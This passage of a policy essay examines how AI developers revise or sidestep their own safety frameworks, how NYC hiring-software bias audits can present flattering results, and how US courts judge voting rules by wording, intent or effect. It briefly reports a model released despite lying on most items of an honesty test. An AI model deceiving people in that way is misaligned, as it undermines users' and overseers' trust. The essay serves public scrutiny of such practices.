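The EU Code offers more protection because the AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. This duty remains when a developer rewrites its framework, so the regulator could object to the new version itself. How much this matters will depend on whether the regulator is willing to overrule a developer's technical judgment.

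Gallagher, of the watchdog group the Midas Project, which tracks changes in these policies, argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that all three measures let companies decide what to commit to and check their own compliance. She says the laws lack adequate minimum standards, independent verification and any barrier to weakening a commitment once it becomes inconvenient. She also thinks California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is too small to deter anyone. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion, roughly what she reports for Anthropic in early 2026, takes in that much in about 26 minutes.

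The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Gallagher quotes, considers the loose drafting of SB 53 arguably a strength. He argues that the technology changes too fast for legislators to know the best standards, and that technologists should take the lead. Gallagher largely agrees that legislators shouldn't write technical standards, but she would give the job to someone other than the companies. Her model is American accounting, where an independent board under a federal regulator writes the rules for company accounts.

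Developers can also choose which document the law will bind them to. Anthropic's main safety framework was its detailed Responsible Scaling Policy, but just before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. According to Gallagher, this second document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the second document, and would learn little about the commitments in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

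### Three revisions

Three changes to developers' frameworks in 2025 and 2026 show how differently a company can loosen a rule.

| Revision | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Required safeguards did not depend on what competitors did | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security for its next tier of models had to protect against theft by most insiders | Insiders with access to the systems that process a model's weights no longer counted |
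| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place | No general commitment to pause |

Under its new clause, OpenAI would confirm that the risks in the world had really changed before making any adjustment, and it would announce the adjustment publicly. The same revision removed persuasion from the dangers that the framework tracked, because OpenAI thought other policies could handle it better. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, objected that OpenAI had also cut back a commitment to test specially trained versions of its models, without listing this among the changes.

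Anthropic's 2025 revision was narrower but worse timed, coming eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that tier of security. The tier protects a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, criticized Anthropic for relaxing the standard just before having to meet it. In Anthropic's favor, the company applied the rest of the standard to Opus 4 as a precaution, before establishing that the model required it.

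The central promise in earlier versions of the policy was that if a model reached a given level of ability, Anthropic would put matching safeguards in place or pause. Those versions did let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had already crossed the same threshold without them. The 2026 revision removed that central promise, dropping the pause and relying more on regular risk reports, including those that METR has reviewed.

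Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, defended the change. According to Gallagher, he said the old rule had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

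As Karnofsky argued, if crossing a threshold would stop a company's business, its staff have a strong reason to find that no model has crossed it, and they test less honestly. Removing the penalty could make their reports more candid. But an outside examiner could also have relieved that pressure without removing the penalty. Kaplan's concern was how a pause would hurt Anthropic if others did not pause. Neither man argued that a model past the threshold had turned out to be safe without the safeguards.

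Gallagher concludes that the policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. The comparison with Texas is weakest here, because the Texas legislature wanted the outcome that the Constitution forbade, while Anthropic publicly gave up a promise that no law had required it to make.

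### Telling a correction from an escape

Frameworks have to change because their tests become less useful over time. Suppose a developer promises not to release a model that lets beginners complete more than 20 percent of a dangerous laboratory task. Its new model scores 24 percent. The developer then discovers that its graders had counted some failed steps as successes, and the corrected score is 17 percent. It publishes the error, keeps the 20 percent limit, and regrades its older models, whose scores also fall.

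A second developer gets the same 24 percent and raises its limit to 30. It says the old limit was too cautious and that its competitors have no limit. Both developers can now release their models, but only the first has learned anything new about its model.

When a developer changes a rule, an auditor can ask what evidence prompted the change and whether it would have justified the same change a year earlier, when no model was close to the limit. The auditor can also apply the old and new versions to the same set of models. If the only verdict that changes is the one on the model awaiting release, the developer should have to justify the change in detail.

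Companies study a threshold most closely when a model approaches it, so honest corrections will tend to cluster then too, and timing alone can't show whether a change was one. A fair reviewer would look at the direction of the changes over several years, because a developer that is really correcting errors should sometimes find that its rules were too loose.

A developer can also get around a condition without rewriting it. xAI's August 2025 framework barred the release of a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on an honesty test called MASK. One week later, Gallagher reports, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding.

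In February 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity, a rating that appeared to require safeguards against misalignment under the company's framework. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. It admitted that it had no robust way to measure that ability. Adler and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz both found the wording clear, but no independent body could decide the question before release. A reviewer who compared only successive versions of these frameworks would have missed both cases.

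One partial remedy is to let a developer tighten its framework immediately but require a delay before it can loosen the framework. If a weaker limit applied only to models whose training began after the change, the developer could still correct a bad rule but couldn't use the correction to release a model that had just failed. A developer with strong evidence of a grading error would need a quicker route, and someone outside the company would have to judge that evidence.

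## New York City's audits of hiring software

The laws that hold AI developers to their own safety frameworks are too recent to have produced much evidence. New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of some hiring software since July 2023, and researchers, journalists and state officials have checked how employers responded. Very few employers published an audit, and outsiders can't tell how many of the rest broke the law. An employer that does publish can report that its software strongly favors one group, change nothing, and still comply.

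### What employers must do

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores, ranks or sorts people who have applied for a job or promotion in the city. An employer may not use such software unless an independent auditor has checked it within the past year. The auditor must test for disparate impact, meaning a heavier effect on one race or sex, even if the employer didn't intend it.

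The employer or employment agency that uses the tool is responsible for the audit. The law places no duty on the vendor that built it, partly because a city has little power over software companies based elsewhere. A vendor may commission an audit for its customers to rely on, but each customer must still make sure there is one. The auditor cannot work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either.

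The employer must then post a summary on the jobs section of its website. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the summary to give the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants and the results for each group. The employer must also give applicants ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, but need not offer them any other way to apply. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

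The law sets no passing score for audits. The same department enforces the law, and its list of common questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that employers don't have to take "any specific actions" whatever an audit finds. Other laws still forbid discrimination, but a separate city commission handles those complaints. The council expected that publishing audit results would lead applicants to avoid employers with bad results and employers to demand fairer software.

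### How 0.60 becomes 0.85

The audit's main figure is the impact ratio. An auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward, and divides it by the highest rate of any group. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that Local Law 144 does not mention.

Suppose one employer's tool selects 60 of 200 men and 18 of 100 women. The auditor then adds data from other employers that use the same tool.

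| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| First employer | 60 of 200 (30%) | 18 of 100 (18%) | 0.60 |
| Other employers | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 135 of 500 (27%) | 0.90 |
| All together | 360 of 1,200 (30%) | 153 of 600 (25.5%) | 0.85 |

The first employer can now post a ratio above 0.8, although a woman who applies there is still only 60 percent as likely as a man to move forward.

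The city's rules allow an employer to rely on an audit that pools data from several employers, as long as it gave its own data to the auditor. In an example in the final rule, an employer with three years of statistically sufficient records may still rely on a pooled audit. The other employers may have used the tool to fill different kinds of jobs. The summary must explain where the data came from, but the employer does not have to publish its own ratio separately.

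Pooling has a reasonable purpose, since a firm with 20 applicants a year can learn almost nothing from its own numbers, and a large pool better shows how the tool behaves in general. But employers set different cutoffs for the same tool, so the pooled results may be wrong for any one of them.

An auditor may use test data (any data other than records of real use) only if there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. The employer with three years of records could not use it. But the department has set no standard for the quality of test data or for statistical significance, which it leaves to the auditor to judge.

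The auditor may also leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, although the summary must still give that group's size and selection rate. This rule is hard to get right, as the department's first sample audit shows. Only one of the audit's 23 ratios is below 0.8, the 0.789 for Native American women. They are 17 of the 2,571 applicants, so the auditor could have omitted the one unfavorable ratio. But if the tool had selected one more of them, the ratio would have been 0.90, so the 0.789 is weak evidence.

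Pooling can push a group below the 2 percent threshold. If 12 of the first employer's 300 applicants are Native American, they make up 4 percent of its data, and the auditor must calculate a ratio for them. If the other employers' 1,500 applicants include 15 more, the group falls to 1.5 percent of the pool and the auditor can leave it out.

Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, auditors compare how often each group scores above the median of all applicants. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) calls this measure unrealistic because employers set their own cutoffs. Suppose a tool scores 200 men and 200 women, and 100 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 40, and 30 of those are men, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview.

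### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for the audits of 391 employers. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, drew this sample at random from a list mostly of employers that had hired recent Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and its profiles on two job sites, as a determined applicant might. The researchers checked the students' findings, then wrote to the employers to ask what the students had missed.

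| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in the city | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both an audit and a notice. The sample leans toward employers of graduates, and the students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices sent by email. Even so, other searches also found few audits. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) counted about 25 companies with audits a year later.

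Wright and colleagues declined to call the other 373 employers violators. An employer with no posted audit may use no such tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have an audit that it is hiding or that it posted on a web page nobody could find. It may also have notified applicants by mail. Some of these are violations and some are not, and an outsider cannot tell which applies. The researchers called this uncertainty "null compliance".

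The definition of a covered tool causes much of the uncertainty. The tool must "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the final rule, that means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law doesn't cover an employer that gives the software's score and a recruiter's rating equal weight, unless the employer can use the score to overrule the recruiter. Two companies could run identical software on the same applicant, and only one would need an audit.

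The employer decides which description fits, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the decision. Of the 26 employers that completed the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company posted a bias audit under a long disclaimer saying that the law did not cover its tool.

### What auditors encountered

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023 for *Auditing Work* (2024). Most liked the law's aim but thought it worked badly. One compared the law to the first pancake, which always comes out awful but has to be made before the others.

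People familiar with the rulemaking said that vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. The public record partly supports this. In the last round of comments, civil society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" condition, warning that employers would use it to claim they were exempt. The city kept the condition, as industry commenters wanted.

Auditors had trouble getting data. The employer has to produce the audit, but the records are often held by the vendor, which may refuse to share them or cite a confidentiality agreement. One auditor described having to be aggressive with a vendor to get the data the audit needed. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the city's rules don't specify how an auditor should get access to a tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it.

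That freedom would make cheating easy. The auditor who had confronted the vendor said that if the firm acted in bad faith, "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but that it would never do so. The city lets an employer limit the data to certain regions or periods if the summary explains why.

Some auditors also reported the practice of guessing applicants' race or sex from their names, which the city forbids. One client had no records of applicants' sex and assumed that half were women because about half of the national population is. An auditor using that data could calculate every ratio correctly without learning anything about how the tool treats women.

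### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over 18 months gathering every audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 44 reports from 31 organizations, covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report says that more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants, though much of that software may fall outside the law.

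About three quarters of the reports used real hiring records and 16 percent used test data. One auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the audit could not show whether the software favored any group. Another report's test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

Readers also often could not tell how much of the data in a pooled audit came from the employer that posted it. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue probably included results from the same underlying analyses. The rules may well permit this, but an applicant to JetBlue would learn little from its report about JetBlue's own hiring.

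Most audits also lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the pooled audit in the table had left out 100 more people of unknown sex, all of them women. If the tool had rejected them all, the women's rate would be 153 of 700 and their ratio 0.73. If it had selected them all, the ratio would be about 1.20. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for audits that disclosed how many people were missing and found that 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8. They consider the extreme case unlikely. The figure fell to 28 percent under the milder assumption that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others.

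Most of the ratios that employers published look good, but many audits contain at least one poor one. Wright and colleagues counted ratios and found only nine of 386 below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues counted audits and found at least one such ratio in 53 percent of them. If each ratio had a 2.3 percent chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, an audit with 23 ratios would contain at least one about 42 percent of the time. The later collection was also much larger.

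### The state's check on the city

In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized both the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews.

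These figures come from secondary accounts. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, the city received two complaints in two years. State auditors made 12 test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's general helpline, and N'dure reports that 75 percent of them went to the wrong place. According to both accounts, the city reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies.

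According to the comptroller's newsletter, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department also had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. State auditors faced the same difficulty, which may be why they called the 17 violations they found "potential." Still, the city had found just one, so it was missing signs that the auditors could see.

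The department promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI conducts many of these bias audits, so stricter enforcement would probably bring it business. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* told companies to expect more aggressive enforcement by the department generally. The department had a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff.

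New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how hiring software affects employees. Illinois has gone further, prohibiting the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and requiring employers to give notice since January 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

### Why so few employers published

The 26 replies to the Cornell survey are unlikely to be typical, so they don't establish that most employers that published no audit were exempt from the law. The researchers had sent 387 follow-up emails, so about 7 percent of employers completed the survey, and an employer that knew it was breaking the law had good reason not to. Some of the 23 that considered themselves exempt may also have misread the rule, or read it as favorably to themselves as they could.

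Lawyers may have advised some employers not to publish audit results. One continuing violation costs at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and until at least 2025 researchers knew of no case in which the city had enforced the law. But a published impact ratio of 0.60 could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case that costs far more. Wright and colleagues think not publishing could therefore be safer even for an employer that knows the law covers it.

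Several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer took down a posted report with ratios below 0.8 in two areas, though it may have stopped using the tool. The interviews do not show how common this was, but even a moderate amount would distort the public results. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half get a ratio below 0.8. If 40 of the employers with good results publish and only 5 of those with bad results do, the public sees 45 audits, and 89 percent of them have ratios of at least 0.8.

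Weak enforcement made this easier, but better staff alone would not fix it. The city relies mostly on complaints, and applicants can't complain about software they don't know exists. Receiving only two complaints in two years therefore doesn't show that employers were complying.

Employers' power to decide whether the law covers them probably matters most, because it hides everything else. When a Southern registrar rejected a Black applicant, the Justice Department could compare the applicant's form with others. An employer that decides its software is exempt files nothing with the city, so outsiders can't tell whether the decision was honest.

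### What the ratios cannot show

Research shows fairly clearly that few employers post audits, that applicants have great difficulty finding them, and that many posted audits omit information a reader would need. Nobody has the data to tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, because researchers don't know how many covered tools employers use, and the published audits may be the most flattering ones.

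Even complete and honestly reported impact ratios would not settle whether a hiring tool is biased. Gupta (2025), in *Regulatory Policies on Ethics Evaluations for Large-Scale AI Systems*, points out that the required figures do not account for differences such as education. Suppose 80 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men are qualified for a job, and the tool selects 50 of each. The impact ratio is 1.00, although the tool rejected at least 30 qualified women and selected enough men to include every qualified one. A ratio of 0.60 could reflect real differences in qualifications, a biased tool, or both.

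The audits also don't compare the software with human recruiters, and no law requires employers to measure recruiters' bias. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York to comply with the audit law. Applicants for those jobs may now be judged by people who are more biased than the software was.

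## Judging a rule by its wording, its intent or its effect

Auditors who calculate impact ratios judge hiring software by its effect. They could instead judge it by the wording of the employer's policy, or by the employer's reasons for choosing it. American judges have used all three approaches on neutral rules for more than a century, and have reached opposite conclusions about the same rule depending on which they used.

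### Reading the rule

In facial review, a judge looks only at a rule's wording. This is quick, but it allows almost every voting restriction that the Southern states adopted after 1890.

In June 1896, an all-white grand jury in Washington County, Mississippi, indicted Henry Williams, a Black man, for murder. Jurors had to be qualified voters, so Williams argued that the state's rules keeping Black men from voting had also kept them off the jury. The trial court disagreed, an all-white jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to hang.

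The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in 1898. Justice Joseph McKenna wrote that the rules did not discriminate on their face, and that Williams had shown "only that evil was possible under them". Williams also argued that the convention had meant to disfranchise Black citizens. McKenna answered that the Court had "no concern" with that purpose unless the laws or the officials had carried it out.

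Twelve years earlier, in *Yick Wo v. Hopkins*, the Court had looked beyond the wording of a San Francisco law that required the city supervisors' consent to run a laundry in a wooden building. The supervisors turned down about 200 Chinese owners and approved all but one of the other applicants. The Court held that officials deny equal protection when they apply a law that looks fair "with an evil eye and an unequal hand."

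Williams had no such figures. He alleged that officials had misused their discretion, but McKenna found nothing "direct and definite" about how or when they had done so. The Court's summary of his motion gives the number of Black voters under the old laws, 190,000, but not the number who remained under the new ones. A challenger with better evidence might therefore have won. Pildes notes that Southern politicians read the decision this way and feared that proof of racial effects would get their laws struck down.

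The Supreme Court later upheld North Carolina's literacy test too, in *Lassiter v. Northampton County Board of Elections* (1959). Louise Lassiter, a Black citizen of the county, had refused to take the test and argued that the law was invalid on its face. The Court unanimously rejected her argument. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that a state could reasonably want voters who could read about the issues, whatever their race. He added that officials could use a fair-looking literacy test to discriminate, but Lassiter had not tried to prove that they had.

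The state had adopted this test in 1900 along with its grandfather clause. In 1936 its supreme court praised the test for bringing "light out of darkness as to education". Pildes cites research by Kousser, which found that school spending rose after disfranchisement, but so did the inequality between Black and white schools. Ten years after *Lassiter*, the Court ruled against Gaston County in a case about the same literacy requirement. This time it judged the requirement by its effect, because Congress had by then told judges to do so.

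Judging a rule by its wording can also mean rejecting a useful one. A law that requires officials to record each applicant's race could fail because it mentions race, but without such records nobody could have counted how many Black voters Southern officials turned away.

### *Giles v. Harris* and the refusal of a remedy

Jackson Giles voted in Montgomery, Alabama, from 1871 to 1901. He worked as a janitor in the federal courthouse and led the Colored Men's Suffrage Association. When registrars refused to register him under the new state constitution, he sued for himself and more than 5,000 other Black citizens of the county. According to Pildes, the educator Booker T. Washington secretly arranged and paid for the case while publicly advising Black Southerners to accept segregation.

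Giles wanted a court to order the registrars to enroll him and the others. In 1903 the Supreme Court refused, six to three. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes gave a logical reason and a practical one in the opinion, which Gillman and colleagues reprint.

Giles claimed that Alabama's whole registration scheme was a fraud on the Constitution. Holmes's logical reason for refusing relief was that, if so, the Court could not join in the fraud by "adding another voter to its fraudulent lists". His practical reason was that an order would not work. If most white Alabamians meant to keep Black citizens from voting, he wrote, "a name on a piece of paper will not defeat them", and the Court was not prepared to supervise elections. Apart from damages to individuals, he concluded, relief would have to come from the people of the state, or from Congress and the president.

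Holmes was right that Giles's request was inconsistent, since Giles was asking for a place on a list that he called void. But under Holmes's reasoning, courts can do less about discrimination when a state discriminates more thoroughly. A court can instead strike down the unlawful rules and leave the older ones in force, as the justices did with Oklahoma's amendment in *Guinn* twelve years later. Alabama's older rule, from 1868, gave all adult men the vote, and Giles had voted under it for 30 years.

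Giles then sued for damages, and Alabama's supreme court used Holmes's logic to rule against him. It reasoned that if the state's constitution was void, the registrars had no power to register Giles and so had not wronged him by refusing, and that if it was valid, they were immune from suit. In 1904 the U.S. Supreme Court let that ruling stand. One month later, a House committee declined to decide whether South Carolina's constitution was lawful because it considered the courts the "proper forum" for such questions, even though the Court had told Black voters to go to Congress.

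Holmes's practical reason is harder to dismiss. A white supremacist leader in North Carolina boasted in 1898 that the U.S. Army did not have enough soldiers to make white men give up the vote. Restoring the vote to Black Southerners after 1965 took Congress, the president, the courts and federal officials sent into Southern counties. The historian Michael Klarman, quoted on a Dickinson College course blog, called *Giles* "among the Court's most candid confessions of limited power". He thinks a ruling for Giles would probably have changed little in practice.

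Pildes disputes Holmes's picture of a united white population. Alabama's 1901 constitution passed by 26,879 votes, with 57 percent in favor. Twelve counties with large Black populations reported late and favored it by 36,224 to 5,471. In some of these counties, the votes in favor were three times the number of white men who could vote, so officials had almost certainly counted Black men as voting to disfranchise themselves. In the rest of the state, the constitution lost by 3,874 votes. North Carolina's amendment won only 58.6 percent, even though violence had kept almost all Black voters from the polls. Disfranchisement failed in Maryland.

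These figures show that many white voters opposed the new constitutions, but many had their own votes to protect and might not have defended those of Black citizens. A ruling for Giles might well have failed in Alabama but still helped in North Carolina. It would also have removed the House's excuse for doing nothing.

### Proving intent

Under an intent test, a judge asks why officials adopted a rule. Courts usually apply this test in constitutional cases because the Constitution's ban on discrimination mostly covers purposeful discrimination. The evidence can include speeches, drafts, the order of events and any departure from normal procedure. Sometimes the rule's effect alone is enough to prove intent.

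In 1957 Alabama's legislature changed the boundary of Tuskegee from a square to a 28-sided figure. The change removed all but four or five of the city's 400 Black voters from the city, but no white voters. The law described only the boundary. Charles Gomillion, a professor at the Tuskegee Institute, sued with other residents. In *Gomillion v. Lightfoot* (1960), the Supreme Court held that these facts, if proved, would amount to "a mathematical demonstration" that the legislature was separating voters by race. The Court could infer this purpose without legislators' speeches because nobody had offered another explanation that fit the result.

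An intent test is easier still to apply when drafters state their purpose openly. In *Hunter v. Underwood* (1985), the Court unanimously struck down part of the list of crimes that disqualified people from voting under Alabama's 1901 constitution, after the provision had been in force for 84 years. The evidence of intent included the convention president's speech about establishing white supremacy.

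Later legislators can make evidence of a rule's original intent useless by adopting the rule again. Mississippi dropped burglary from its 1890 list of crimes that disqualified people from voting in 1950, and added murder and rape in 1968. In 1998 a federal appeals court upheld the amended list, which still included most of the original crimes, because it reasoned that the later votes had removed the original's discriminatory taint.

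An intent test also misses harm that nobody planned, such as the harm from Gaston County's fairly marked literacy test. And it can disqualify a good rule because its authors had bad motives. According to Pildes, Southern states seem to have adopted the secret ballot mainly to keep illiterate people from voting, and Black turnout fell sharply. Almost every democracy now uses secret ballots, for much better reasons.

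### Counting effects in hiring

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned racial discrimination in employment. Until then, Duke Power had kept Black workers at its Dan River plant in North Carolina in the labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job elsewhere in the plant. On July 2, 1965, the day the ban took effect, the company began requiring new employees in the better departments to pass two aptitude tests. It already required a high school diploma, which 34 percent of white men and 12 percent of Black men in the state had in 1960. Dividing the second rate by the first gives an impact ratio of 0.35, the measure New York now uses.

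In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court accepted the lower courts' finding that the company had not intended to discriminate, but still ruled against it. White employees hired before the company began requiring diplomas had kept their jobs without one and were performing well, so the rule did not identify who could do the work. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract", and cited the *Gaston County* decision on the effects of unequal schools.

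*Griggs* made employers liable for disparate impact. Once a challenger has shown the unequal effect, the employer can defend the rule by showing that the job requires it. This defense protects a trucking company that rejects applicants with poor eyesight, even if one group has poor eyesight more often.

Five years later, in *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Court declined to apply the same standard to constitutional claims. Applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C., had to take a written test of verbal ability, which Black applicants failed about four times as often as white applicants. Justice Byron White wrote that an unequal effect could be evidence of a discriminatory purpose but did not by itself violate the Constitution. He worried that a standard based only on effects would endanger a wide range of tax, welfare and licensing laws, because many of them burden poor people more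 heavily, and therefore Black people too. The police had also been actively recruiting Black officers, which was evidence against a discriminatory purpose.

White worried that an effects test could wrongly condemn officials who didn't intend to discriminate. A city that raises its bus fare to pay for repairs could fail the test, because the increase falls hardest on whichever group rides the bus most. An effects test can also miss deliberate discrimination. If an official rejects the only two Black applicants because of their race, two rejections are too few to show a statistical pattern.

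### Congress chooses results for voting

Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 bans racial discrimination in voting nationwide. Its original text closely followed the Fifteenth Amendment. In *Mobile v. Bolden* (1980), the Supreme Court had to decide whether that text covered discriminatory effects.

Mobile, Alabama, elected its three city commissioners by citywide vote. About 35 percent of its residents were Black, and they had never elected a candidate of their choice. Where voters divide by race, a citywide majority can win every seat. Lawyers call this vote dilution, because members of the minority can cast ballots but the election system gives those ballots less weight. Four justices concluded that neither Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act nor the Fifteenth Amendment forbade vote dilution unless the city had intended it, and the challengers lost.

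The ruling quickly reduced the number of vote-dilution suits filed by private plaintiffs, from 60 the year before to 10 the year after, as Justice Elena Kagan recounts in her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026).

Congress amended Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act in 1982 to forbid any voting rule that "results in" a denial of the vote on account of race. A Senate report explained that officials could almost always offer a non-racial reason for their actions, and could lay "a false trail" of official statements to support it. Opponents feared that the new test would lead to racial quotas for elected offices. Senator Bob Dole's compromise defined a violation as giving members of a racial group "less opportunity" than others to take part in politics and elect representatives. It also said that no group had a right to seats in proportion to its share of the population.

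In *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986), the Court turned this into a procedure for judging district maps. Challengers had to show that:

- the minority group was large enough, and lived close enough together, to be a majority in a reasonably shaped district
- its members tended to vote for the same candidates
- white voters usually voted together to defeat those candidates

A judge then weighed local conditions, such as the history of discrimination and the state's reasons for the map. Under these requirements, a suit failed if the state's Black residents were too scattered to form a district. Kagan points out that suits also became harder to win as neighborhoods integrated and voters stopped dividing by race, so the law applied less often where it was no longer needed. The number of successful suits had fallen in every decade since 1982.

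### *Louisiana v. Callais*

About a third of Louisiana's people are Black. In 2022 the legislature drew a map with one majority-Black district out of six, and a federal judge found that it probably violated Section 2. The legislature then drew a second majority-Black district, which ran about 250 miles from Shreveport to Baton Rouge. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026), self-described "non-Black voters" sued, arguing that the legislature had unlawfully sorted voters by race.

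On April 29, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed with them, six to three. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a state needs a compelling reason to draw districts by race. Obeying Section 2 could be such a reason only if Section 2 required the district, and he concluded that it had not. He held that a map violates Section 2 only if the evidence supports "a strong inference" that the state intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race.

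To meet this standard, challengers must produce an alternative map without using race to draw it. Their map must serve all of the state's lawful goals, including helping one party, just as well as the state's map does. They must also show that Black and white voters vote differently in ways that party loyalty cannot explain. Judges must focus on intentional discrimination today and give much less weight to past discrimination.

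Alito relied mainly on the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids only purposeful discrimination. In his view, Congress cannot enforce a right by "changing what the right is". He also relied on the words "less opportunity than other members of the electorate". Any voter's chance of electing a favored candidate depends on who else lives in the district, and therefore on the criteria the state used to draw it. Alito concluded that minority voters are entitled to whatever chance those criteria produce, as long as the criteria are lawful.

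He added that conditions had changed since *Gingles*. Black turnout had been higher than white turnout in two of the last five presidential elections. Race and party preference are now correlated in much of the South, and since 2019 federal courts have refused to hear complaints that a map unfairly favors a party. A challenger could therefore present a complaint about party as one about race. Alito also thought that, because computers can generate millions of maps, challengers could easily find a fairer map that met all the state's goals, if one existed.

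Kagan answered with an imaginary state. A round district in the middle is 90 percent Black, and the five around it are 90 percent white. Most Black residents vote for Democrats and most white residents for Republicans. The legislature draws six new districts, each containing one slice of the circle. If the districts have equal populations and the slices are equal, every new district is about 23 percent Black. Black voters, who could elect one of the six representatives before, can now elect none.

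Under *Gingles*, the old district would have shown that a fairer map was possible. Under *Callais*, if the state says it wanted six safe Republican seats, the challengers' map must also contain six, so it cannot include a majority-Black district that votes Democratic. Kagan concluded that the Court had turned a results test back into an intent test that challengers would almost never pass. She also relied on *City of Rome v. United States* (1980), in which the Court let Congress ban discriminatory effects, partly because hidden intent is hard to prove. The Court had upheld a similar challenge to Alabama's map only three years before *Callais*.

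Alito replied that his standard "does not demand a finding of intentional discrimination". He said a challenge could still succeed if, for example, a state's own criteria produced many possible maps with majority-minority districts and the state rejected all of them without a legitimate reason. That resembles the inference in *Gomillion*. But any partisan aim counts as legitimate, so a legislature that has read the opinion will have a reason to offer.

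Louisiana's history supports one of the majority's complaints, since the state faced a lawsuit over a map with one majority-Black district and then over a map with two. But Kagan has the stronger argument about the new standard, which relieves the state by letting it list the goals that any fairer map must meet.

Later events in Alabama suggest that even a finding of intent may not be enough to block a map. Just Security's *Bang, Bang, Bang* recounts that a three-judge court found the state's 2023 map intentionally discriminatory and rejected the claim that its aims were partisan. The Supreme Court told the judges to reconsider in light of *Callais*, and they reached the same conclusion "with great reluctance and dismay". On June 2, 2026, the Supreme Court let Alabama use the map anyway, again by six to three.

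*Callais* concerns district maps and does not bring back literacy tests or poll taxes, which other provisions of the Voting Rights Act forbid. Rules on how people cast their ballots had already become harder to challenge under Section 2 after a 2021 case about an Arizona law. The Court upheld that law, which made it a crime to collect and deliver someone else's mail-in ballot (Bomboy, 2026, *The Supreme Court’s Callais decision sets new framework for racial gerrymandering*). Kagan wrote that no Section 2 suit against a restriction of this kind had succeeded since.

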